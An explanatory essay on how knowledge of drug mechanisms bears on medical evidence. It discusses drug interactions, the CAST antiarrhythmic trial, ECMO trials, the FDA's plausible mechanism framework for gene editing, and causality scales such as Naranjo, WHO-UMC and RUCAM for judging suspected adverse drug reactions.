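Knowing how drugs work helps doctors predict interactions between them, which they could hardly discover by trials alone, since even a hundred drugs form 4,950 pairs. Aspirin and ibuprofen, for example, enter the same narrow channel in the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. Aspirin disables the enzyme permanently but leaves the blood quickly, whereas ibuprofen blocks the channel for some hours. Researchers showed in 2001 that someone who takes ibuprofen first may lose the protection against blood clots that a daily aspirin provides, because the aspirin is gone before the channel reopens.

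Lithium is a partial exception, because doctors can predict many of its interactions without knowing its target. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so some diuretics and low-salt diets make it build up in the blood. In the late 1940s, some American heart patients on low-salt diets used lithium chloride in place of table salt, and several died.

Mechanisms also help doctors choose doses. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme that aspirin disables, so a daily dose far too small to treat a headache is enough to reduce clotting. Aronson and colleagues give the example of enoxaparin, an anticoagulant usually dosed by total body weight, although lean body weight is a better guide to how fast the body clears it. The difference hardly matters in the slimmer patients who often take part in trials, but an obese patient may receive a toxic dose.

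Vane's discovery also helped chemists design successors. It explained why aspirin harms the stomach, since prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining. Researchers later found a second form of the enzyme, COX-2, which is more involved in inflammation, and companies developed drugs such as celecoxib to inhibit it selectively. But chemists can also find new drugs without starting from a target. *How were new medicines discovered?* examined small-molecule drugs approved in the United States between 1999 and 2008 that were the first to work in a new way. Researchers had found 28 of them by looking for useful effects in cells or animals, and 17 by starting from a target. The proportions depend heavily on how one classifies each discovery, and in other counts more of the drugs came from starting with a target.

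### Harms that long use does not reveal

Decades of use by millions of people are good evidence that a drug with an unknown mechanism does not cause common, immediate harms. Hoffmann's father, for example, could tell without a trial that salicylic acid made him vomit. Long use is much weaker evidence against harms that are rare, appear late or resemble an ordinary illness.

Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver, mostly affects children who are recovering from influenza or chickenpox. Aspirin had been on sale for about eighty years before studies linked it to the syndrome. Each doctor saw few cases and could easily blame the infection. American authorities began to warn parents in the early 1980s. Reported cases fell from 555 in the peak year, 1979–80, to no more than 36 a year from 1987, although nobody has fully explained how aspirin contributes to the disease.

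Trials can also miss rare or delayed harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a single case. Other harms may appear only after a trial has ended. Doctors had prescribed lithium for more than twenty years before reports in the 1970s drew attention to kidney damage in long-term users.

Knowing how a treatment causes harm can be useful even when it is unclear how the treatment helps. In the 1960s, doctors reported that paracetamol overdoses can destroy the liver. By 1973, researchers had found that a toxic by-product does the damage once it has used up the liver's glutathione, a protective substance. This led to an effective antidote, acetylcysteine, which helps the liver replace glutathione. Companies can also use such knowledge before anyone is hurt. Aronson and colleagues describe how some drugs cause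 dangerous heart rhythms by blocking a particular potassium channel in the heart. Companies now routinely test new drugs for this effect in the laboratory and abandon those that show it.

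## Accepting a treatment mainly on its mechanism

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs because they suppressed premature heartbeats, before anyone had tested whether the drugs saved lives. Survivors often have these beats, which start in the heart's main pumping chambers before the next normal beat is due. Those who had them frequently were more likely to die suddenly. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths.

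The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. A registry record reproduced by Veeva describes a preliminary stage in which patients knowingly took the drugs. Only those who responded entered the blinded stage, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

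The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began, because too many patients on them were dying. The table shows the final totals by cause after an average of ten months, as reported in NEJM Journal Watch.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
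| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one patient in 21. If the drugs had made no difference, the probability that at least 63 of the 89 deaths would fall in the drug group would have been less than one in 10,000.

Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practices. A doctor with 20 such patients would see an average of 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. Since heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly, she would probably attribute the deaths to the disease.

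### The missing step

The reasoning behind the drugs ran as follows.

1. The drugs suppress premature beats.
2. Survivors with frequent premature beats are more likely to die suddenly.
3. So the drugs will prevent sudden deaths.

Step 1 was true, and the preliminary stage had confirmed it in the same patients who entered the blinded comparison. Step 2 was also true, but it is only a correlation. A badly damaged heart may produce premature beats and also be more likely to stop, in which case suppressing the beats would not protect the patient. Even if premature beats trigger some fatal rhythms, step 3 follows only if the drugs have no other important effects. The usual explanation for the deaths is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can start a fatal rhythm where the muscle is short of oxygen.

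*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued to pursue the idea with a third drug, moricizine, and tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems. They stopped that trial early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

Howick uses the rhythm drugs to argue that good clinical studies can overturn reasoning from mechanisms. They can, but this is no objection to the Russo-Williamson thesis, which requires a correlation between the treatment and the outcome as well as a mechanism. Before CAST, nobody had established a correlation between these drugs and survival. The trial counts against relying on a mechanism alone, and supporters of the thesis also reject doing that.

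Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for supporters of the thesis, because both kinds of evidence seemed to support the treatment. Oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. In one of several favourable studies, researchers followed 2,656 users and 3,437 non-users for ten years or more, and the users had lower death rates from every cause except cancer. But in 2002 a randomised trial found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women on hormones. Supporters can reply that the earlier studies had not established a correlation in Williamson's strict sense, because users and non-users differed in other ways. Howick notes a clue available at the time: non-users were also more likely to be murdered, which the treatment could not explain. Some researchers still think the therapy may protect the hearts of women in their fifties, since many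 women in the trial were older.

### Other treatments that failed

In a 2011 book, Howick lists treatments that doctors adopted because of a mechanism and that later proved useless or harmful. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ Movement*, discusses the list and gives the example of grommets, tiny tubes that surgeons put through the eardrums of children with glue ear. The tube equalises the pressure on both sides of the eardrum so that the fluid can drain. Wilde writes that doctors now think grommets offer no benefit, which goes slightly too far. Trials have found that children with grommets hear better for some months, but children without them then largely catch up because glue ear usually clears up without treatment. The mechanism was real, but surgeons could not infer from it how much a child would gain over waiting.

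Mistaken advice about how babies should sleep caused many more deaths. From the 1940s to the 1980s, many doctors and childcare books recommended putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, partly because they thought a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Choking was rare, and babies on their stomachs were several times more likely to die suddenly in their sleep. When health campaigns reversed the advice around 1990, such deaths fell by more than half in several countries. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded in 2005 that a review of the available studies could have revealed the danger by 1970.

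Besides the risk of undiscovered mechanisms, Wilde warns that people find a good story about a mechanism so convincing that they stop investigating. The advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs shows both problems. It was easy to imagine a baby choking on its back, and nobody had thought of a mechanism by which lying on the stomach could kill.

### Parachutes

Doctors accept many treatments that have never been tested in a randomised trial, such as opening a blocked windpipe or using an electric shock to restart a heart. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell mocked the demand for trials in a spoof review of parachutes. They found no randomised trials of parachute use and suggested that the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one.

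Parachutes are a poor example of accepting something on its mechanism alone. The physical case for them is very strong. A person in free fall reaches about 55 metres per second, and a parachute reduces this to about 5.5. The energy of the impact depends on the square of the speed, so it falls by a factor of 100. But people have also seen what happens to those who fall from aircraft with and without parachutes, and the difference is far too large for any confounder to explain.

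Parachutes are also a poor model for most of medicine. In 2018 Michael Hayes, Vinay Prasad and colleagues examined 35 medical practices that authors had compared to parachutes. They found randomised trials of 22 of these practices, and the trials showed a clear benefit for only six. Prasad later helped to write the FDA policy described below.

### ECMO for newborns

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) comes closer to a medical parachute. In some newborns, the blood vessels of the lungs stay narrow after birth, so too little blood picks up oxygen. An ECMO machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, which keeps the baby alive while its lungs recover. In early reports, about 80% of babies given ECMO survived, compared with about 20% of similar babies treated conventionally in earlier years.

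Several teams then ran randomised trials of ECMO. In the first, at the University of Michigan, a baby's chance of being assigned to a treatment rose each time that treatment succeeded or the other failed. Only one baby received conventional treatment. A team at Harvard planned to stop randomising once four babies had died in either group. After it stopped, it gave ECMO to 20 more babies, and 19 survived.

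| Randomised comparison | Survived with ECMO | Survived with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Harvard, 1989 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 63 of 93 (68%) | 38 of 92 (41%) |

John Worrall thinks the American trials were unnecessary, because doctors already had good evidence that ECMO was better, and therefore wrong, because five babies died in the control groups. Worrall (2007) argues in *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine* that evidence in medicine follows the same general logic as evidence anywhere else. If the earlier reports were strong evidence by that logic, their lack of random assignment was no reason to repeat the comparison.

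He also denies that randomisation guarantees comparable groups, since chance can leave some factor uneven. Wilde compares this to a lottery, in which each ticket will probably lose although one of them must win. This is correct but matters less than it seems to, because imbalances in different factors partly cancel out. A significance test also already accounts for how large a difference in outcomes they could produce together by chance, whereas no such calculation comes with records from earlier years.

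The best argument for the trials is that the old survival figure was misleading. If survival with conventional treatment had really been 20%, there was less than a 1% chance that six or more of Harvard's ten control babies would survive. Either care had improved or the babies were less ill. This makes the Michigan result less impressive. If each baby had a 20% chance of surviving without ECMO, the probability that all eleven would survive is one in 49 million. At 60%, the survival rate among Harvard's controls, it is one in 276.

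ECMO also carries serious risks. Surgeons often had to close off one of the main arteries to the brain, and the drugs that stop blood from clotting in the machine can cause bleeding in the brain. Doctors needed to know whether the extra survivors would be severely disabled. The British researchers followed the children for years and found that ECMO had saved lives without increasing severe disability.

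Worrall was right about which treatment was better, but the early reports exaggerated how much better. They suggested that ECMO saved 60 babies in 100, whereas the British trial found that it saved 27. Saving 27 was still enough to justify using ECMO. Researchers could have corrected the early figure without randomising anyone, by comparing babies given ECMO with babies treated conventionally at the same time in other hospitals. This would have been less reliable than a trial, but doctors who believed in ECMO would not have had to withhold it from any baby.

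### The FDA's "plausible mechanism" framework

Some diseases are too rare for the usual kind of trial. *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record* describes an infant who could not properly clear ammonia from his blood because of mutations in one gene. In February 2025, doctors gave him a therapy designed to correct his variant, under a permission that covered only him. He could later eat more protein and needed less medication. His doctors did not take a liver sample to count the corrected cells, because the procedure was too risky.

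The case of the boy, known as Baby K.J., became the model for a new FDA policy. In November 2025, *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (Prasad and Makary, 2025) proposed a way to approve such treatments. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025), a company would begin by treating consecutive patients with therapies made for each of them.

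The FDA followed this in February 2026 with draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, which focuses on gene editing and therapies based on RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells. The table lists the five things a company must show and the doubt each one helps remove.

| What the company must show | Doubt it helps to remove |
|---|---|
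| A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality causes the disease | The target may be only a sign of the disease |
| The therapy acts on that abnormality or on a closely connected step | The therapy may leave the cause untouched |
| Researchers know well how the disease develops in untreated patients | The patients might have improved anyway |
| The therapy reached and changed its target | It may have failed inside the body |
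| Patients improved, or the disease took a better course | Changing the target may not help |

The fifth requirement means a plausible mechanism is not enough, despite the framework's name. For ordinary approval, the FDA also accepts improvement in a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, but only if research has established that the biomarker predicts benefit.

The legal standard has not changed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the company still needs substantial evidence of effectiveness, here from one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA is more flexible about what counts as such a study. Ropes & Gray note that the main evidence may come from the first study in humans, and that researchers may compare patients with their own earlier condition instead of with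 a control group.

The strength of this kind of comparison depends on how predictable the disease is. Suppose that none of 40 untreated patients has ever improved. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate of improvement without treatment could still be as high as 7%. Even at that rate, three treated patients would all improve by luck only about once in 2,700. But if half of untreated patients improve temporarily over the same period, all three would improve by luck one time in eight.

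This makes the framework best suited to large effects on steady diseases. Friends of Cancer Research reports that patient groups want it to also cover therapies that only slow a disease. Such a therapy could help every patient without having an obvious effect in any one of them. Companies may also lack good records of untreated patients. The National Organization for Rare Disorders, quoted by RAPS, complains that the FDA has previously rejected natural history studies, including some by prestigious institutions.

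### Patients who were not in the trial

The mechanism matters most when a company wants to treat mutations that nobody in its study had. A gene editor uses a guide molecule to find the right place in the DNA, so a company can often redirect it by changing only the guide. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quotes the FDA officials' example of one disease with 150 mutations, which might need 150 therapies. Under the February draft, a company could add further versions to an approved product based on a well-supported mechanism.

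In October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*. It covers how to apply for a licence for these products and how to manage them after approval. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes it as a framework for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. Comments were due by 27 November. Neither of the FDA drafts is binding on the agency or on companies.

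The shared mechanism is better evidence that a new version will work than that it will be safe. An editor that corrects one mutation in liver cells will probably correct a neighbouring one if laboratory tests show that the new guide leads it to the right place. But each guide may also lead the editor to different wrong places, where a change could cause cancer. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE 2026) objects that the February draft gives no criteria for deciding when the differences between versions are too great.

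### The critics

Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) presents comments on the February draft from Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who study medical ethics and research policy. They support the framework for mutations found in one patient or a few. Their main worry is that the FDA will apply it more widely and lower its standards. The draft tells companies to explain why a randomised trial is not feasible, and to document that the variant is unique to the patient. But the 2025 article suggested that common diseases could qualify, and a senior FDA official, Tracy Beth Høeg, later said the agency would not limit the framework to extremely rare ones. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe had also objected to the FDA announcing a policy in a journal article, contrary to its own rules on guidance.

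CAST is a good reason to share their worry about common diseases. Heart attacks are common, and the rhythm drugs did change their target, but only a comparison of many patients revealed the deaths. A company that can recruit hundreds of patients does not need to infer a benefit from a handful. ISPE likewise asks the FDA to warn that reaching the target, or having a plausible mechanism, does not by itself confirm a clinical benefit.

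A related change affects many more drugs. Arnold & Porter report that in February 2026 Makary and Prasad announced that the default requirement for all drugs would be one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can include mechanistic science. The usual requirement had been two trials, although roughly half the drugs approved in 2025 already relied on a single large one. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of a favourable significant result in one trial, its chance of getting one in both of two trials is 1 in 1,600. A mechanistic finding gives the same protection as a second trial only if a useless drug is equally unlikely to produce it. Evidence that the heart drugs suppressed premature beats would have given no protection, because they did this whether or not they saved lives. Makary and Prasad seem aware of the problem, since they say the FDA may still require two trials when a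 drug's mechanism is vague or when the outcome is only a stand-in for what matters to patients.

### When a mechanism can be most of the evidence

These cases suggest that before relying mainly on a mechanism, doctors need evidence that the target causes the outcome and that the treatment changes the target in their patients. They also need to know what would happen without treatment, because a few patients can then be enough to show an effect that would otherwise take hundreds to detect. And they should ask whether the treatment could do harm that would go unnoticed or be blamed on the disease.

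| Treatment | Did the target cause the outcome? | Was the outcome predictable without treatment? | Could serious harm go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | Yes, speed kills on impact | Yes, almost everyone dies | Hardly |
| ECMO for newborns | Yes, lack of oxygen kills | Less than the early reports suggested | Yes, disability may appear years later |
| Gene editing for K.J. | Yes, the mutations caused the disease | Partly; many such babies die early, but not all | Yes, a wrong edit could cause cancer much later |
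| Rhythm drugs after a heart attack | Unproven | No, 96.5% of the placebo group survived | Yes, the deaths looked like the disease |
| Putting babies to sleep on their stomachs | Rarely, since few babies choke | Yes, nearly all babies survive | Yes, each doctor saw few deaths |

A doctor should decide how much hidden harm to risk by what the patient stands to lose. Without treatment, K.J. might have died or suffered brain damage long before anyone could find out whether the therapy might cause cancer twenty years later, so it was reasonable to treat him. A healthy baby gains almost nothing from sleeping on its stomach, so even a very small risk is too much. Williamson's distinction between acting on a claim and establishing it applies well to K.J. His doctors could act on a good mechanism and a desperate need without settling whether the therapy would help the next child.

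Approving a product for other children requires more evidence, and some of it can come only after approval. Under the February draft, companies are expected to keep collecting safety data, and to keep measuring the benefit if it might fade. Each company can learn only a limited amount from a small number of patients. If a gene editor causes cancer in one patient in 100, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 20 patients will develop it. Doctors will detect such a harm sooner if companies pool their results across all versions that use the same editor.

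## Judging a single case: causality scales for suspected drug reactions

A rare harm that trials miss is usually discovered through reports about individual patients, and somebody has to judge whether the drug was responsible in each case. An established generic claim does not settle this. Ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, can cause a persistent dry cough, but people who take it also get coughs from infections, asthma and smoking. Suppose ten in 100 people develop such a cough in the months after starting ramipril, compared with three in 100 similar people who don't take it. An assessor who knows only that a patient takes ramipril and has such a cough should put the chance that the drug caused it at 70%, by the same reasoning as for Bob and his aspirin.

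To do better, she needs facts about the patient. She asks when the cough began, whether it cleared when the patient stopped the drug (doctors call this dechallenge), whether it returned when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge), and what else could have caused it.

Improvement after stopping a drug is fairly weak evidence, because many symptoms go away by themselves. Patients also tend to stop a drug when they feel worst, and are then likely to improve whatever they do. A symptom that returns after restarting is harder to explain as a coincidence, since it would have to appear by chance twice. But restarting can be dangerous, and good evidence of this kind is therefore scarce. Danan and Teschke (2015), in *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury*, call deliberate re-exposure unethical after a suspected liver reaction, because the second injury may be worse than the first and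 is sometimes fatal. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of reports in the FDA's 2024 data (6,228 of about 1.48 million).

### The Naranjo scale

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) turned these considerations into ten scored questions. To see how the scale works, consider an invented patient, Anna, who is 58 and has never taken ramipril or a similar drug. Three weeks after starting ramipril, she develops a dry cough, which her doctor hears. She does not smoke and has no sign of infection, and tests for asthma, acid reflux and lung disease find nothing. She stops taking ramipril, the cough clears within two weeks, and she does not restart the drug.

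The table gives the points listed in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury caused by drugs. "Do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
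| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | No: +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in the blood or other fluids at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 | Not measured: 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Dose unchanged: 0 |
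| 9. Did the patient react similarly to the same or a similar drug in the past? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| Total (possible range −4 to +13) | | | 7 |

A total of 9 or more means that the reaction is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Anna's reaction is "probable". The only missing fact that could raise it to "definite" is whether her cough would return if she took ramipril again. If it did, her total would be 9. If it did not, her total would fall only to 6 and the reaction would still be "probable". That rating would be hard to defend, because the most informative test available would have given evidence against ramipril as the cause.

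The instructions for question 4 create a different problem. According to LiverTox, an assessor may answer "yes" without a rechallenge if the link is well known and restarting the drug would be unsafe or unethical. Suppose a patient has a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, and the other answers match Anna's. He scores 9, so his reaction counts as "definite" even though nobody gave him penicillin again. Three of those points, one from question 1 and two from question 4, come from the general claim that penicillin can cause such reactions, which doesn't establish that it did so this time.

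### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions. The two organizations developed the WHO-UMC system, in which an assessor chooses a causality category by judgement instead of adding up points.

| Category | Roughly what it requires |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping, a recognisable drug effect or clearly identifiable event, and a return on restarting where that was appropriate |
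| Probable/likely | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, recovery after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another explanation is also plausible; facts about stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, or a plausible explanation elsewhere |
| Conditional/unclassified | The assessor needs more data and expects to get them |
| Unassessable/unclassifiable | The facts are too few or contradictory, and nobody can supply more |

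Assessors disagree about whether a "certain" rating always requires a rechallenge. *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013), from New Zealand's drug regulator, Medsafe, requires one only "if it was appropriate", whereas Ha and colleagues require a positive rechallenge.

Anna's reaction is probable under WHO-UMC too, but the two methods diverge when one fact in her record changes.

| Change to Anna's record | Naranjo | WHO-UMC |
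|---|---|---|
| None | 7, probable | Probable |
| She restarts ramipril and the cough returns | 9, definite | Certain |
| Nobody looked for other causes | 5, probable | Possible |
| Nobody recorded whether the cough cleared | 6, probable | Possible |
| She had a chest infection when the cough began | 4, possible | Possible |

On the Naranjo scale, points for one answer can make up for missing points on another. WHO-UMC sets several requirements for "probable", and a case that fails one of them drops a category however well it meets the others. WHO-UMC is therefore stricter about missing facts, but it relies more on the assessor's judgement of what counts as "reasonable" or "unlikely".

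### A scale for one organ

The Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM), which a French drug company published in 1993, deals only with liver injury. It has two versions, for different patterns of injury. The table shows the version for damage to the liver cells themselves, which release an enzyme called ALT into the blood when damaged.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Time from taking the drug to the injury | +1 or +2 |
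| Course of ALT after stopping | −2 to +3 |
| Heavy drinking, and age of 55 or over | 0 to +2 |
| Other drugs or herbs | −3 to 0 |
| Search for other causes | −3 to +2 |
| Whether the drug is already known to harm the liver | 0 to +2 |
| Response to accidental re-exposure | −2 to +3 |

A RUCAM total of 9 or more makes the drug a "highly probable" cause, 6 to 8 "probable", 3 to 5 "possible" and 1 or 2 "unlikely", while 0 or less excludes it. RUCAM's criteria are much more specific than the Naranjo scale's. For example, the drug gets three points if ALT falls at least halfway back to the normal limit within eight days of stopping, and two if this takes up to 30 days. RUCAM also lists seven common alternative causes, including several kinds of viral hepatitis, and deducts two points if doctors have ruled out fewer than five, whereas the Naranjo scale deducts nothing if the assessor never looked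 for other causes.

Danan and Teschke updated RUCAM in 2015. They defined heavy drinking more precisely and specified which tests rule out each alternative cause. Because they left the points unchanged, they saw no need to validate the scale again. Their reasoning is doubtful, since a new definition of heavy drinking can change a patient's total score even if the points stay the same. In 2022, American and Spanish researchers published a computerised revision called RECAM, which no longer gives points for age or drinking.

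RUCAM's original validation is still more informative than most because it used cases in which accidental re-exposure had shown which drug caused the injury. The developers left the re-exposure result out of the scoring and tested the scale on 49 drugs that had caused the injury and 28 that had not. RUCAM correctly classified 86% of the drugs that had caused the injury and 89% of those that had not. Of the drugs it classified as causes, 93% were correct, but this figure depends on the mix of cases, and almost two-thirds of the drugs tested had caused the injury. If only one suspected drug in ten had, about 46% of those classifications would be correct.

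*Challenges and Future of Drug-Induced Liver Injury Research* objects that drugs already known to harm the liver score higher than new ones. This can be sensible when judging a single case, because a drug known to cause liver injury is more likely to be the cause. But it also makes new harms harder to recognise, because the first cases of injury from a drug get no points for earlier reports.

### Where mechanisms enter

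None of the ten Naranjo questions asks how the drug could have caused the event. Questions 3, 4, 8 and 9 mostly compare the same person with and without the drug, or on different doses, so they concern whether the drug made a difference to that person. Questions 5 and 6 help rule out other illnesses and the patient's expectations as causes. Question 2 checks only whether the event came after the drug, and question 10 only whether the event happened. Question 1 asks about the general claim that the drug can cause this reaction, which may rest entirely on clinical studies.

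On the Naranjo scale, pharmacology matters most in question 7, because somebody has to know which concentrations are toxic, and in the part of question 3 about antagonists. If a patient is barely breathing and recovers within minutes of receiving naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, the doctor learns that an opioid was responsible and how it was acting. Pharmacology has a larger role in the WHO-UMC system, since an assessor needs some idea of how a reaction develops to judge whether its timing is plausible. For example, onset within minutes of a dose is plausible for a severe allergic reaction but not for a tumour.

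In Anna's case, the mechanism adds little. Ramipril blocks an enzyme that normally breaks down bradykinin, a substance that probably irritates the airways when it builds up. This explains how the drug could make her cough, but the same process might occur in a patient whose cough comes from asthma. A trace of the mechanism in the patient's own body would be stronger evidence. Danan and Teschke give the example of paracetamol overdose, in which the drug leaves measurable compounds bound to protein in the blood. Most liver reactions at normal doses leave no such trace, which is one reason doctors need a scale.

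Rocca and Anjum (2020), in *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health*, give mechanisms a larger role. They argue that an assessor needs theoretical knowledge, such as how the drug works or what similar drugs do, to tell which details of a patient's story matter. They are right, and the assessor needs this knowledge even before scoring begins. An assessor who did not know that blood pressure drugs can affect the airways might never connect Anna's cough with her medication.

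Rocca and Anjum also discuss n-of-1 trials, which are usually the closest doctors come to re-running a case many times, as engineers can with an AI system. Suppose Anna took ramipril for five periods and an identical placebo for another five, in random order, and coughed in every ramipril period and no placebo period. If the drug made no difference, the chance of such a match would be one in 252. Rocca and Anjum hold that even this result remains a correlation until somebody supplies a plausible mechanism. That asks too much of a single-case claim, because random order and blinding would already have made chance, expectation and other illnesses poor explanations. Anna could reasonably conclude that ramipril makes her cough without knowing about bradykinin.

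### Events after vaccination

Stopping and restarting are much less useful for vaccines, because a doctor cannot withdraw a vaccine after injecting it, and many people get only one or two doses. The World Health Organization therefore has a separate method for judging whether a vaccine caused an event in a particular person. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) describes its main steps.

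1. Check that the vaccination came before the event and that the diagnosis is valid.
2. Ask whether there is strong evidence of another cause. If so, the event is "inconsistent" with a causal link to the vaccination.
3. Ask whether the vaccine is known to cause such events, or whether a faulty product or a mistake in giving it might be responsible. If so, ask whether the event fell within the period of increased risk.
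4. Ask whether there is strong evidence against a causal link.
5. Classify the remaining events as "consistent", "indeterminate", "inconsistent" or "unclassifiable".

Step 3 explicitly includes biological plausibility. In the version that Abate and colleagues used, published evidence, biological plausibility or a specific test in the patient was each enough to move on to the question about timing. This makes the step easy to pass, since researchers can often think of a plausible mechanism. Step 2 is stricter, because strong evidence of another cause ends the assessment even though two causes can act together.

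Suppose a 20-year-old man develops myocarditis three days after a Moderna vaccination, and tests find no infection or other cause. The link between the vaccine and myocarditis is known and the timing fits, so his case is "consistent" with causation. "Consistent" is the right word because young men also get myocarditis without vaccination, and nothing in his record shows that he would have stayed well without the vaccine.

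### How far assessors agree

If two careful assessors give the same case different grades, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between assessors, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two assessors each call 80% of cases possible and 20% probable. If they assigned those labels at random in these proportions, they would agree on 68% of cases. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

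Naranjo and colleagues asked two doctors and four pharmacists to judge 63 published cases, first using verbal definitions and then, six weeks later, using the new scale. LiverTox summarises a Spanish comparison of the Naranjo scale with RUCAM. *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* tested WHO-UMC with three assessors at a Brazilian university hospital.

| Study | Method | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
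|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | Verbal definitions | 63 | 41–57% | 0.21–0.37 |
| Naranjo and colleagues | Naranjo scale | 63 | 83–92% | 0.69–0.86 |
| Spanish study in LiverTox | Naranjo scale | 225 liver cases | 45% | 0.17 |
| Spanish study in LiverTox | RUCAM | 225 liver cases | 72% | 0.71 |
| *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* | WHO-UMC | 90 | Not given | As low as 0.10 |
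| Ha and colleagues | WHO-UMC, after practice | 337 drug–event pairs | Not given | 0.76 |

The Naranjo scale did far better in its developers' own study than in the Spanish one. The developers took their cases from leading medical journals, which tend to publish well-documented reports, while the Spanish cases came from a registry and involved an organ the scale wasn't designed for. Training also affects agreement. The three experts in Ha and colleagues' study agreed too little in a first pilot and reached the higher figure only after they discussed how to interpret the categories. Assessors in different countries who haven't had that discussion will probably agree less.

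Naranjo and colleagues' assessors disagreed most on Question 5, about other causes. This is a serious weakness, because the answer can change the total score by three points and the whole case often depends on it.

Assessors can agree and still be wrong, as Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged. They had no independent way to find out which reactions the drugs had caused, so they compared the scores with the consensus of three experts, all of whom had co-written the paper. The scores also had a correlation of 0.82 with those from an older, longer scale. The two scales therefore ranked the cases similarly, but both could still overestimate or underestimate the likelihood that the drug was the cause.

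### Points and probabilities

Nobody derived the points on the Naranjo scale from how often drugs turn out to be responsible, so its "probable" category, despite the name, does not correspond to a known probability that the drug caused the reaction. Naranjo and colleagues conceded that there was "no empirical demonstration" for the four categories and suggested using the raw scores instead. Raw scores avoid arbitrary boundaries, but a score of 7 does not correspond to a known probability either.

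A Bayesian assessment gives the probability that the drug caused the reaction. Each new fact about the patient multiplies the odds that it did, just as a positive trial multiplies the odds that a treatment works.

Suppose the invented rates at the start of this section apply to people who, like Anna, have no other obvious cause of a cough. The odds that ramipril caused her cough are then 7 to 3. Suppose also that 70% of ramipril coughs clear within two weeks of stopping the drug, compared with 35% of other coughs, and that 80% of ramipril coughs return when the drug is restarted, compared with 10% of other coughs.

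| What the doctor knows | Factor | Probability that ramipril caused the cough | Naranjo total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna takes ramipril and coughs | – | 70% | 6 |
| The cough clears after she stops | 2 | 82% | 7 |
| It then returns when she restarts | 8 | 97% | 9 |
| Or it does not return | 0.22 | 51% | 6 |

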